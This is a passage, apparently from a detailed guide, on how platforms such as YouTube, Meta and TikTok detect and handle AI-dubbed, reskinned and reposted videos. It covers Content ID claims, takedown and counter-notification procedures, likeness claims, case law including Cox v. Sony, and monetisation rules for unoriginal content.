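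Exactly a year later, Meta extended it to reels posted on Instagram. Eligible creators receive a notification, but The A.V. Club's *Meta announces "Content Protection" for comedians robbed by AI* (2026) reports that Meta hadn't said who would qualify. Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026) says creators can put a brand partner or a second account on a list of permitted users. An original creator who has licensed a Spanish dub can therefore keep the tool from flagging it.

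TikTok also has a matching system, which Arnórsson and colleagues describe as similar in design to Content ID. TikTok hasn't published comparable figures on how many people can use it.

Some newer tools look for people instead of copied footage. Meta alerts creators to possible impostor accounts, according to Social Media Today, and YouTube can search for a creator's face in other people's AI videos. These tools may help against a dub with redrawn lips, but they offer little help against a reskin, which usually replaces the face and renames the character.

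### Copied jokes with new pictures

Julia Jasunas reported an AI character that was telling her joke on Instagram. According to Bot Mutiny, she told WIRED that Meta had found no violation because the account was presenting the joke as its own and wasn't pretending to be her. WIRED found that such accounts had copied videos from eight comics.

In October 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, responded to another performer's complaint by saying that a ban on AI content wouldn't be practical, but that Instagram wanted to stop people from using AI to rip off creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*).

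Meta's content protection tool, which reached Instagram the next month, only partly addresses this. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands content protection to Instagram*, quotes Meta as saying the tool looks for "visual matches of your original videos", and wonders how it will handle AI versions in a completely different setting. If AI has replaced the comedian, the stage and the lighting, the copy may not visually match the original.

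Meta is testing a separate system called script detection. A spokesperson quoted in *At last! Instagram cracks down on the AI joke thieves* (Richardson, 2026) says the system helps find copies that reuse a script or jokes but change the visuals with AI. Only a small number of creators are in the test, though Meta plans to expand it soon. Mosseri warned that Instagram "will not get everything right at first".

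Reports differ on what Meta's system compares. Technopolis News describes a search for the creator's original audio, which ordinary fingerprinting can already do. Such a search would catch a reskin that keeps the comedian's voice but miss one that replaces it. Mosseri and the spokesperson refer to scripts and jokes, which suggests the system compares the words. Meta hasn't published its method or any test results.

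Software can transcribe two videos and look for shared phrases, which should catch a routine copied word for word. To catch a paraphrase or a translation, the software has to compare meaning. Language models can turn a sentence into a list of numbers that stays similar when the sentence is reworded or translated. In 2020, Google researchers tested such a model, LaBSE, on sentences in 112 languages, and it found the correct translation about 84% of the time. The test used short written sentences, which are much easier to match than an error-prone transcript of a ten-minute video.

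A system like this could probably match the Spanish Great Fire dub to the English script, but it might also match the script to an independent Spanish history of the fire, because both describe the bakery, the wind and the Lord Mayor. Copyright doesn't protect those facts, but a comparison of meaning doesn't separate them from the source creator's way of telling them. Script detection should therefore work better for jokes and fiction than for explainers, and better for close copies than for loose retellings.

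### Lawful videos that match

Lowering the detection threshold to catch heavily altered copies would help many source creators, but it would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. On a large platform, even a small error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose that 1,000 of a million uploads are unlicensed AI remakes. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other videos would produce 900 correct matches and 999 false ones.

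Other mistakes come from bad information about rights, even when the software identifies the music correctly. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded recordings of old classical works that nobody should have claimed under YouTube's rules. Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads that should not have been flagged. It also failed to handle works protected in some countries but not others.

Commentary is harder still for matching systems to handle, because a match can be accurate even when the use is lawful. Clips from the Bold Guy skit made up about 23% of the Kleins' lawful video. A matching system could report that share correctly, but the figure wouldn't show that the Kleins had stopped the clips to criticise them. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that current filters can't meaningfully take copyright exceptions into account, and that the true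 number of false positives is therefore probably higher than reported. The audit by Arnórsson and colleagues deliberately excluded fair use, so its error rates don't cover commentary.

These matches can change what people publish. *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026) discusses research finding that many YouTubers who make reaction videos and similar work struggle to understand the copyright rules, which leads to disputes and removals. Some also hold back material they might otherwise have posted.

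EU law requires large sharing platforms to make best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified, without blocking lawful uploads. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. No current fingerprinting system can make that distinction for a review or a parody, so a person has to watch the video.

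Commentators also get less protection from these tools than the people they comment on. Facebook says reaction videos and compilations typically aren't eligible for content protection, because a tool for owners shouldn't let people claim footage they borrowed. That is reasonable, but it means a commentator may be unable to use the tool against accounts that copy the commentary. If the tool flags the commentator's video, the creator whose work it reviews is the first to decide whether to block it.

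## Copyright claims, takedowns, strikes and disputes

A copyright owner who finds a copy on YouTube can use one of two procedures. A Content ID claim follows YouTube's own rules and normally affects only one video. A removal request follows section 512 of the DMCA and puts the uploader's whole channel at risk. A Content ID dispute can turn into a removal request if neither side backs down.

The table gives YouTube's current deadlines. The claimant is whoever made the claim or the request.

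| Stage | Who has to act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID dispute | The claimant | 30 days |
| Content ID appeal | The claimant | 7 days |
| Scheduled removal | The uploader, to avoid a strike | 7 days |
| Copyright strike | Usually nobody, because it expires | 90 days |
| Third strike, for channels in the YouTube Partner Program | The uploader, to save the channel | 7 days |
| Counter notification | The claimant, by taking legal action | 10 US business days |

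### A Content ID claim against the Spanish dub

Suppose the repurposer uploads the ten-minute Spanish dub of the Great Fire video with the original music still under the new voice. Content ID recognises the music and makes a claim for the record label that owns it. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* explains that an owner can block the video, track its views, or earn money from its advertising, sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader. The label can choose differently for each country, so people in Mexico might see the dub with advertisements while people in Spain can't see it.

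The channel doesn't get a strike for the claim, and the dub stays online unless the label blocks it. But if a repurposer cuts the dub into Shorts, YouTube blocks any that run one to three minutes and have an active claim, even if the copyright owner only wanted to track them.

The repurposer can accept the claim or remove its cause by muting the song, replacing it or cutting out that part of the video. Replacing the song ends only the label's claim. If the claim leaves the video online, the label has at most tolerated the use of its own music, which isn't the same as giving permission.

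### Dispute and appeal

An uploader can dispute a claim if they have the necessary rights, if an exception such as fair use applies, or if the system has made a mistake. The source creator's licence for a track covers only the source creator's own video, so the repurposer would be wrong to rely on it in a dispute, but YouTube doesn't decide whether the argument is valid. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the label has 30 days to release its claim, reinstate it or request removal of the video. If the label does nothing, the claim expires.

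Claimants judge their own claims, which seems unfair. YouTube says it doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine what counts as fair use. This is reasonable for licences, which are often private, but it means no neutral person considers the uploader's argument at this stage.

If both sides want to earn from the video, YouTube holds the money until they resolve the dispute. It holds all the revenue if the uploader disputes within five days of the claim. YouTube's *Monetisation during Content ID disputes* says that if the uploader disputes later, the claimant gets what the video earned before the dispute, and YouTube holds only what it earns from the date of the dispute.

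If the label reinstates its claim, the repurposer may be able to appeal. The label must then either submit a removal request within seven days or give up the claim. An uploader whose video is blocked may be able to skip the first dispute and start with an appeal, an option that YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* calls "Escalate to appeal".

The label can ask YouTube to remove the dub immediately or in seven days. During the seven-day delay, the repurposer can avoid a strike by deleting the video, or by cancelling the appeal and leaving the claim in place. Suppose the repurposer disputes the claim on 1 March and the label uses all its time. Its first answer is due on 31 March and its second on 7 April, and a scheduled removal would take effect on 14 April. The repurposer may have less than these six weeks, because a claimant can submit a removal request at any point during the dispute.

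### A removal request from the source creator

The source creator doesn't have Content ID, but anyone can submit a removal request. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* requires contact details, a description of the original work, a signature and a direct link to each copy. The creator can't ask YouTube to remove a whole channel.

In the request, the creator must also state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor the law authorises the use. They must then confirm that the information is accurate and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they own the right or act for its owner. The penalty applies only to this last declaration, so a creator who honestly misjudges fair use hasn't committed perjury.

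The creator can delay the removal by seven days, which gives the repurposer time to delete the dub and avoid a strike. The creator can also ask YouTube to prevent further uploads of the same content. YouTube checks that the request is complete and appears valid, then removes the dub and shows the claimant's name in its place. In the second half of 2023, YouTube removed the video in response to 86% of requests made through its public form.

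### Strikes and the loss of a channel

A valid removal request normally produces a copyright strike. After a first strike, the uploader has to answer four multiple-choice questions in YouTube's Copyright School. The strike then expires 90 days after it was issued. According to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, an uploader with three strikes can lose the account, all its videos and any associated channels, and can't create new channels.

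This rule is hardest on people who publish many unlicensed dubs. Someone who dubs one video from each of thirty creators can lose their channel if three of those creators complain within 90 days. Spreading the dubs across separate channels may not help, because YouTube can also close linked channels. Deleting the video doesn't clear a strike, according to YouTube's *Understand copyright strikes*.

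Channels in the Partner Program get seven more days after the third strike before YouTube closes them. They stay online during that time but can't upload anything. If they submit enough valid counter notifications to bring the number of strikes below three, YouTube delays the closure until those cases are over.

The repurposer can also ask the source creator to retract the request. This might lead to a licence, or to an agreement that the repurposer will take down the other dubs.

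### What the repurposer accepts by signing

An uploader can ask YouTube to restore a removed video by submitting a counter notification. The form in YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* requires the uploader's full legal name, physical address, telephone number and an explanation in their own words. The uploader must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the video was removed because of a mistake or misidentification. An uploader who knows the dub is unlawful can't truthfully swear this, although an honest but mistaken belief in fair use can be enough.

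YouTube sends the counter notification to the claimant. The claimant's address and telephone number stay confidential unless someone requests them as part of a lawsuit, so the uploader usually discloses more personal information than the claimant does.

The uploader also agrees that a particular federal court can hear the case. This is the court for the district where they live if they are in the United States, or for YouTube's district in northern California if they are abroad. A repurposer in Madrid who signs therefore agrees that the source creator can sue in California, and promises to accept the legal papers. Vondran Legal's *DMCA consent to California YouTube* discusses this consent using *Epic Games v. Mendes* (2018), a case over a removed YouTube video, and suggests that the consent may allow a claimant to serve the papers by email.

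Signing isn't an admission of infringement, and the repurposer can still argue fair use. But a foreign repurposer who signs gives up one of their best early arguments, that an American court has no power over them.

Someone who runs an anonymous channel can't sign with the channel's name. A lawyer or other authorised representative can submit the form instead, which may keep the uploader's contact details private, but the uploader should still expect the consent to bind them. Inventing a name and address puts the account at risk and undermines the sworn statement. Refusing to sign leaves the strike in place and doesn't guarantee anonymity, since section 512 lets copyright owners ask a federal court for a subpoena to identify an uploader.

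YouTube forwards a counter notification to the claimant only if it is complete and clearly explains the uploader's right to use the material. It forwarded only 21% of the counter notifications for removals in the second half of 2023. YouTube gives "I gave credit to the copyright owner" as an example of an explanation it rejects. An uploader who writes only that they added a new Spanish voice will probably fail too. A detailed fair use argument may get past YouTube, even if it would later fail in court.

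### Ten business days to sue

If YouTube forwards the counter notification, the source creator has 10 US business days to prove they have taken legal action. Section 512 directs the platform to restore the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter notification, unless the source creator reports a lawsuit first.

The creator has to seek a court order to stop the infringement; suing for damages alone isn't enough. YouTube also accepts a claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal in the US Copyright Office, but only against an uploader based in the United States. If the uploader is based elsewhere, the creator has to file a lawsuit.

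Two weeks is very little time for someone without a lawyer, especially if they still have to register an American video before suing. The Copyright Office can expedite an application for several hundred dollars, but a creator who can't afford the fee may have to let the dub return despite having a strong case.

Restoring a dub doesn't make it lawful, and the original creator can still sue later. If proof of legal action arrives late, YouTube may remove the video again, according to its *Respond to a counter notification*. *What to Do When You Receive a Message*, the music distributor AWAL's guide for its clients, warns that AWAL can't make a new claim on a video restored this way, so a record label loses that easier option.

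### Why platforms remove videos

A platform that stores and streams an infringing video can be liable too. Section 512 gives platforms a defence, called the safe harbour, against paying damages for what their users upload. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, lists the main conditions for video hosts. A host must act quickly on removal requests and take down material that it knows is infringing or that is obviously infringing. It also can't profit directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control.

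To keep the safe harbour, a platform must also adopt and reasonably apply a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". The statute doesn't set a number of infringements, so the three-strike limit is YouTube's own choice. Section 512 doesn't require platforms to search for infringing videos either, so Content ID goes beyond its requirements. Courts have held that a platform loses protection only if it knows about specific infringing material. Knowing that many users upload copies isn't enough.

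If a platform removes a video in good faith and follows the counter-notification procedure, Section 512 also protects it from claims by the uploader. YouTube therefore has little reason to assess the repurposer's fair use argument. Its safest course is to remove the dub after a valid request and restore it if a valid counter notification doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

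On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold companies responsible for their customers' infringement. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, because it kept serving people who repeatedly downloaded pirated music. The music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, and said it had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but an appeals court later threw out the amount.

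Lower courts had long held a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that the company must have intended the infringement, not merely known about it. A company shows that intent only if it encourages the infringement or offers a service tailored to it. The other two justices agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with this rule.

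The music companies argued that the safe harbour would be pointless if Cox had no liability to escape. Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and doesn't make anyone liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the ruling would make the safe harbour obsolete for internet providers because they could now ignore infringement without risk.

YouTube's position is different because it hosts the videos. Ochoa points out that a hosting company can face liability for its own copying, or for profiting from infringement it could control. Neither kind of liability depends on knowledge or intent, and *Cox* didn't decide the rules on either. Losing the safe harbour would be very risky for a company that sells advertising next to its users' uploads, so Ochoa expects hosts to keep removing videos on request. This seems right, although nobody yet knows how courts will treat a host that doesn't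 qualify for the safe harbour.

The *Cox* ruling may help companies that sell AI dubbing or reskinning tools. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says it will generally be harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. A dubbing tool has many lawful uses, so its maker is probably safe unless it promotes the tool for copying other people's videos. Congress could change this rule. The ruling does not help the person who makes and uploads the dub, because that person infringes directly.

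### The heavier duty in the EU

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, by contrast, treats a large video-sharing platform as communicating its users' uploads to the public, so the platform itself needs permission from copyright owners. Without permission, it is liable unless it can show that it made best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified, acted quickly on notices, and made best efforts to stop the same works from being uploaded again.

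Under American law, the source creator may have to send a new takedown request for each upload of the Spanish dub, whereas under Article 17 of the EU copyright directive, one good notice should also lead the platform to look for later copies. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) cites research suggesting that the directive has led to more copyright removals on YouTube.

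A licence between a platform and a copyright owner also covers users, but only if they aren't acting commercially or don't earn significant revenue from their uploads. A dubbing channel that depends on advertising income therefore can't rely on such a licence. Platforms less than three years old with turnover under €10 million have lighter duties.

Platforms must also give uploaders a complaints procedure in which a person reviews each decision to remove or block a video, and EU countries must provide a way to settle disputes out of court. YouTube also accepts counter notifications from organisations that EU law authorises to act for users, which could help uploaders who don't want to handle the process alone.

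The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting Article 17 and chose not to adopt it. China's procedure is closer to the American one. Its platforms forward the uploader's denial to the complainant, then lift the restrictions if the complainant doesn't sue or go to the authorities within a reasonable time. Since April 2025, Japan has required the largest platforms to answer removal requests, normally within seven days.

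### Billions of claims and very few lawsuits

YouTube's transparency report shows that people rarely follow these procedures to the end. The table gives the 2025 totals from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Stage | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368, up 14% in a year |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608, or 0.51% |
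| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that reached the last stage, where the claimant must sue | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

Copyright owners chose to earn money from more than 90% of Content ID claims. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid them over $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system.

The dispute figures don't show how many claims were correct. Uploaders left 99.49% of claims undisputed, but many may not understand the process, or may think that a small amount of revenue isn't worth the risk of a strike. Two-thirds of disputes succeeded, but people probably dispute the weakest claims, and YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant fails to answer in time.

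Most uploaders give up before the legal stage. YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 show that 94% of those who lost a dispute didn't appeal. Of the appeals that failed, 84% ended because the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video.

In 2025, only about one dispute in 1,200 reached the point where the claimant had to sue or let the video return, and those cases led to no more than about a hundred lawsuits. A repurposer who signs a counter notification therefore has a good chance of getting the video back. But the figures cover every kind of Content ID dispute, including those in which the uploader was right, so they don't show how often source creators sue over unlicensed dubs.

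Uploaders contest ordinary removal requests more often. They sent counter notifications against 9.9% of removals made through the public form, or about 267,000. YouTube also judged that more than 6% of requests through that form were probably false claims of ownership.

### False requests and section 512(f)

YouTube's examples of people who send false takedown requests include competitors who want a rival's video gone, companies trying to hide criticism, and "backdaters", who pretend that they made a video before its real creator did. An unlicensed dubber could use backdating against the source creator. Creators can protect themselves by keeping their raw footage, project files and proof of the first upload date.

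Hallinan and colleagues studied 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement. The creators criticised abuse of manual reporting tools nearly twice as often as automated claims, even though automated claims are far more common. They described harassment, censorship and demands for money. The study can't show how common such abuse is because it only examined people who complained publicly, but it suggests that creators worry more about malicious reports than about mistaken automated matches.

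Section 512(f) lets victims claim damages and legal costs from anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a removal request or counter notification. This can include a repurposer who falsely claims to have a licence. In 2019, YouTube used it to sue Christopher Brady, whom it accused of sending false requests against *Minecraft* creators and demanding money to withdraw them. YouTube also suspected him of taking a creator's address from a counter notification and making a false emergency call to send police to the creator's home. Brady settled for $25,000 and apologised.

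Victims find it much harder to win when the sender owns the copyright but has ignored fair use. The leading case is *Lenz v. Universal*, which began after Universal had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song in 2007. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a request, but that an owner who honestly believes the video isn't fair use isn't liable, even if a court would disagree. The parties settled in 2018.

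A federal court in Massachusetts applied a similar standard in 2026. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, had posted short excerpts from a local television station's recordings of council meetings. In September 2023, the station sent three removal requests covering fifteen videos, and YouTube disabled the channel days before a local election. The journalists sued under section 512(f).

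EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) reports that the station's employee had read about fair use and watched a short video explaining it, but overlooked important points, including how little footage the journalists used and that it showed public meetings. The court ruled for the station because section 512(f) doesn't require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis."

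EFF, a digital rights group representing Channel 781, plans to appeal. It argues that an owner's belief should be reasonable as well as sincere, and points to evidence that the station objected to the journalists' politics. The word "knowingly" in the statute and *Lenz* both support the court's reading. But EFF also has a serious practical complaint that even if a counter notification restored the videos after two weeks, the election would be over by then.

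The Spanish historian who criticises the Great Fire video could face the same problem. If the source creator has her critique removed after considering fair use carelessly, she will probably get it back faster through a counter notification than by suing, and she is unlikely to be compensated.

### Samantha Shokin's recording

Counter notifications don't always work for people with a strong case, either. During the pandemic, the musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. Her YouTube upload drew 125,000 views in four years. In October 2026, she found that YouTube had removed it after a request from a company called Media Nov Records.

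*How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes Media Nov as an AI content mill with 500 channels. Gault reports that the company started in 2025, years after Shokin made her recording, although the company says it has existed since 1996. Nobody there answered Shokin's messages.

Shokin filed two counter notifications, and YouTube rejected both. It told her, "It's unclear to us whether you have a valid reason", and advised her to contact the copyright holder. The old song is in the public domain, but the copyright in a new recording normally belongs to the performer who made it.

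YouTube's screening may have hurt Shokin as much as the original request. If YouTube had forwarded either counter notification, Media Nov would have had ten business days to sue or let the recording return, and claimants rarely sue. YouTube rejected both, so the company never had to choose. YouTube has good reason to reject vague explanations from people who copied a video, but the same screening can stop a real creator who doesn't know which facts to include. Someone in Shokin's position should state that they made the recording, give its date, and explain separately that the song is in the public domain.

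### Likeness claims

A source creator whose face or voice appears in an AI remake may be able to use a third procedure, which relies on YouTube's privacy rules rather than copyright. YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to all adults in May 2026, according to Social Media Today. To enrol, a creator supplies government identification and a short video of their face. The tool checks new uploads for AI-made or altered versions of that face. YouTube says the tool doesn't yet search for voices, but people can report a cloned voice.

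A likeness claim can block a video completely. It doesn't bring a copyright strike or offer the uploader a share of the revenue. Because it isn't a request under section 512, the uploader can't use a counter notification to make the claimant sue or drop the claim.

In August 2026, YouTube announced that it would show copyright and likeness claims together under a new "Claims" menu. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four categories under which uploaders can dispute a likeness claim. The table applies them to a Spanish dub in which software has redrawn the source creator's lips.

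| Dispute category | What it covers | Does it fit the Spanish dub? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Verified permission to use the person's face or voice | Only if the source creator agreed |
| Parody, satire or public interest | Comedy, criticism or newsworthy uses | Not if it is a plain translation |
| Content not altered or made with AI | Authentic, unedited recordings | No |
| Claimed content doesn't appear | Videos without the person's face or voice | No, but it may fit a reskin with a rabbit as presenter |

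Rijo notes that YouTube hasn't said how quickly it will review these disputes or whether a person will always do so. If the dub keeps the source creator's real face and only adds a stock voice, the creator should file a copyright removal request rather than a likeness complaint, because YouTube doesn't remove genuine footage under its likeness rules.

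## Platform rules on payment and reach for unoriginal videos

Copyright and likeness claims depend on somebody objecting to a video, but platforms can refuse to pay for or recommend a video even if nobody complains and it infringes no copyright. For example, nobody in the United States can sue a repurposer for reposting public-domain NASA footage on YouTube, but a channel made up of such reposts isn't eligible for a share of the advertising income.

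### YouTube's reused-content rule

YouTube's rule against "reused content" covers channels that repurpose material from YouTube or another site without adding "significant original commentary, substantive modifications, or educational or entertainment value". YouTube can remove these channels from the Partner Program, through which it pays creators.

The rule applies to the channel as a whole. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on the newest videos, the most viewed ones and those with the most watch time. If they find violations, or can't clearly tell that the creator made the content, YouTube may stop all payments for the channel's videos. A creator with forty videos of their own and ten popular dubs of other people's could lose the income from all fifty.

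Permission from the source creator doesn't prevent this. YouTube says the rule has nothing to do with copyright, permission or fair use, and that a channel can break it without receiving a claim. A repurposer who has paid for the Spanish rights to the Great Fire video can therefore publish the dub lawfully and still earn no advertising money from it. This makes it risky to promise the source creator a fixed sum out of that income. Supplying the dub as an audio track for the original upload avoids the problem, because the video stays on the source creator's channel.

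YouTube also lists borrowed material that it will pay for, including clips in a critical review, sports replays with an explanation of the moves, and other creators' footage with an added storyline and commentary. The list also includes a film scene in which the uploader has rewritten the dialogue and changed the voice-over.

Suppose a repurposer takes the scene from *The Standing Order* in which the baker answers the telephone, and writes new dialogue that makes him a bookmaker taking bets. YouTube may pay for this video. But the video copies the film's pictures, and a joke about gambling doesn't comment on the film, so the fair use defence is weak. The film's owner could still claim the advertising revenue or have the video removed. YouTube warns that copyright still applies to all its examples of acceptable reuse.

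### The rule on mass-produced videos

A separate rule covers channels whose videos are too similar to one another, even if the creator borrowed nothing. YouTube called this "repetitious content" until 15 July 2025, when it renamed it "inauthentic content". YouTube described this as videos that seem to come from a template, with little variation, or that are easy to replicate at scale.

In July 2026, YouTube renamed the rule again, to "generic or repetitive content", and added two categories alongside it. One covers "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, such as endless scenes of animals in distress. The other covers AI characters who pose as human experts and give advice on subjects such as health, law or money. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "This is not a new policy".

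The 2025 version listed channels that only read out other people's text as an example of inauthentic content, but the current version lists them under reused content, which matters to people who work with transcripts. A channel like the one that had an AI narrator read Rob McGibbon's newspaper article aloud therefore falls under the reused content rule, however few videos it makes.

YouTube doesn't object to AI itself. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, says in TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) that AI can help people make more good videos but also lets them make "lots of videos really quickly that are very similar." Music is an exception. In *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that YouTube is excluding fully AI-made tracks from the payouts it funds with music subscriptions.

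### How the rules apply to AI remakes

YouTube gives no example of an AI dub or a reskin, so the entries in this table are inferences from its general wording.

| Remake | Reused content | Generic or repetitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Spanish dub | Probably | Usually not, if the source videos differ from one another |
| Someone else's script in an AI voice | Yes, if the channel publishes nothing else | Yes, if the videos follow one template |
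| New script and commentary over borrowed footage | Probably not | Yes, if the videos follow one template |
| Independent script with new footage | No | Yes, if the videos follow one template |
| Reskinned clip | Probably, if the reviewer recognises the source | Yes, if the same character keeps doing much the same thing |

YouTube's example of the film scene with a new voice-over gives publishers of dubs only weak support, because it involves new dialogue and a translator tries to keep the old dialogue. But YouTube accepts reuse if viewers can tell that there is a "meaningful difference" from the original, and a Spanish speaker who can't follow the English version might well say there is. A reviewer could decide either way, so a business that depends entirely on plain dubs is taking a considerable risk.

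Someone who reskins a video has a slightly better argument. YouTube accepts borrowed footage with audio and visual effects if the editing is substantive and unique to the channel, and replacing a dancer with a rabbit changes the picture a lot. But YouTube also excludes people who make minimal changes to someone else's content and call it their own. If people watch the video for the dance, timing and setting, replacing the dancer may count as a minimal change.

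A reviewer who hasn't seen the source may not recognize a well-made restyled copy, because it looks like an original AI video. The reviewer is more likely to notice repetition across a channel, such as twenty videos in a row that show the same rabbit doing the same dance.

YouTube's rule on AI experts can apply to a remake regardless of who owns the footage. For example, someone might license a real doctor's video about blood pressure and replace her with an invented AI doctor. A channel that publishes such videos can't earn money from YouTube.

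YouTube can stop paying a channel, remove its videos or close it for violating the *Spam Policy*. Under this policy, spam includes reposting popular clips in full without adding anything ("scraped content"), using AI to flood the site with near-identical videos, and altering a video to escape detection, for example by mirroring a television episode. YouTube can also issue strikes for some of these violations. These are separate from copyright strikes, and three within 90 days can end the channel.

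### Re-uploaded Shorts

YouTube shares revenue from ads shown between Shorts among creators according to their views. It doesn't count views of unedited film clips, re-uploads of other creators' videos or compilations with nothing original added. In YouTube's example, a Short with a million engaged views in one country earns $405. A re-upload with the same audience would earn nothing, and the source creator wouldn't receive the $405 either, because YouTube excludes revenue from ineligible views from the pool it shares among creators.

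Until recently, a copied Short could still attract viewers and send them to a paid subscription page. On 1 October 2026, YouTube announced in a help forum post titled "Prioritizing original content on Shorts" that it would also recommend copies less. YouTube said that channels "primarily aggregating or re-uploading other creators' videos without significant changes" will probably get less distribution in the Shorts feed, as quoted in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* (Rijo, 2026).

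YouTube judges the channel here too, so an occasional borrowed clip shouldn't matter. *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts* (Oberoi, 2026) points out that the copies stay online, and that people who cut Shorts from their own longer videos probably won't be affected. The post doesn't say how much a creator has to change, but it rejects "minor technical edits or template-based changes simply to alter a video", which seems to cover applying the same ready-made AI effect to one stolen clip after another.

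Rijo notes that YouTube gave no starting date, no ratio of original to borrowed videos and no way for a channel to check its status. Instagram, which is more open about this, looks at the past 30 days and makes an account eligible for recommendation again once most of its recent posts are original.

### Facebook, Instagram and TikTok

In July 2025, Meta introduced stronger penalties for Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text without permission or meaningful improvement. According to Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025), these accounts temporarily lose access to payment programmes, and Facebook shows all their posts, including original ones, to fewer people. When Facebook detects duplicate videos, it reduces the reach of the copies. Meta was also testing links from copies to the originals.

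At that point, Meta named voice-over as one way to make borrowed material your own. Meta became much stricter in March 2026. *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (Meta, 2026) classifies "narrating what's already on screen" as unoriginal unless the narrator adds something meaningful. Adding captions or borders, or changing the speed, isn't enough either. A Facebook reel of the Great Fire video with only Spanish subtitles added would therefore be unoriginal, and a plain dub probably would be too.

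Meta now expects reels that use other people's footage to focus on a creator who appears on screen and presents new information or analysis. The Spanish historian who criticises the Great Fire video would do better on Facebook if she filmed herself talking. Copyright law doesn't require her to appear on screen, and her fair use defence is equally good if viewers only hear her.

On 2 December 2026, Meta added a penalty for realistic AI content without a label. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Facebook and Instagram will limit the reach of such posts and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. An invented guitarist like "Mila Vasari" would need a label, but a dancing rabbit in a wig wouldn't, because it is obviously unreal. Uploaders can remove the restriction by disclosing their use of AI, even if the video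 is a restyled copy, so the rule is a weak defence against copying.

TikTok's community guidelines, rewritten in September 2025, keep unoriginal videos out of For You, its main recommendation feed, if the uploader has made no creative edits. A typical example is a clip that still carries another person's watermark. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays only for original videos longer than a minute. These rules work better against simple reposts than against AI remakes, because the uploader of a remake can describe a new voice or face as a creative edit.

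### Screen Culture and KH Studio

YouTube's best-known action against unoriginal channels targeted two makers of fake film trailers. Screen Culture, based in India, and KH Studio, based in the US state of Georgia, mixed official footage with AI-generated scenes in trailers for films that were unreleased or didn't exist. Together they had more than two million subscribers and over a billion views.

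In March 2025, the Hollywood news site Deadline reported that several studios, including Warner Bros. Discovery and Sony, had chosen to collect the advertising revenue from some of these trailers instead of having them removed. YouTube then stopped paying both channels. It resumed payments after they added labels such as "fan trailer" and "concept trailer" to their titles, but the labels later disappeared. In December 2025, YouTube closed both channels for breaking its rules on spam and misleading metadata (titles, descriptions and thumbnails).

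The studios could have used copyright law against much of this material, but some chose to take the advertising revenue instead. That didn't protect the channels from YouTube, which had its own reasons to object to trailers that fooled viewers. Someone who republishes a dubbed video is in a similar position when a claimant takes its advertising revenue, because YouTube can still close the channel even if the claimant is willing to leave the video online.

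KH Studio's founder told Deadline that he wanted to explore creative possibilities, not to misrepresent real releases. That is plausible for a video with "concept trailer" in its title, but much less plausible once the label is removed.

### Sixteen AI channels

A larger group of closures followed. In November 2025, Kapwing, a video-editing software company, published a list of the hundred most popular YouTube channels that it considered AI slop (cheap, mass-produced AI videos). By late January 2026, sixteen of them were gone. Those sixteen had about 4.7 billion views, and The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* reports estimated combined earnings of $10 million a year.

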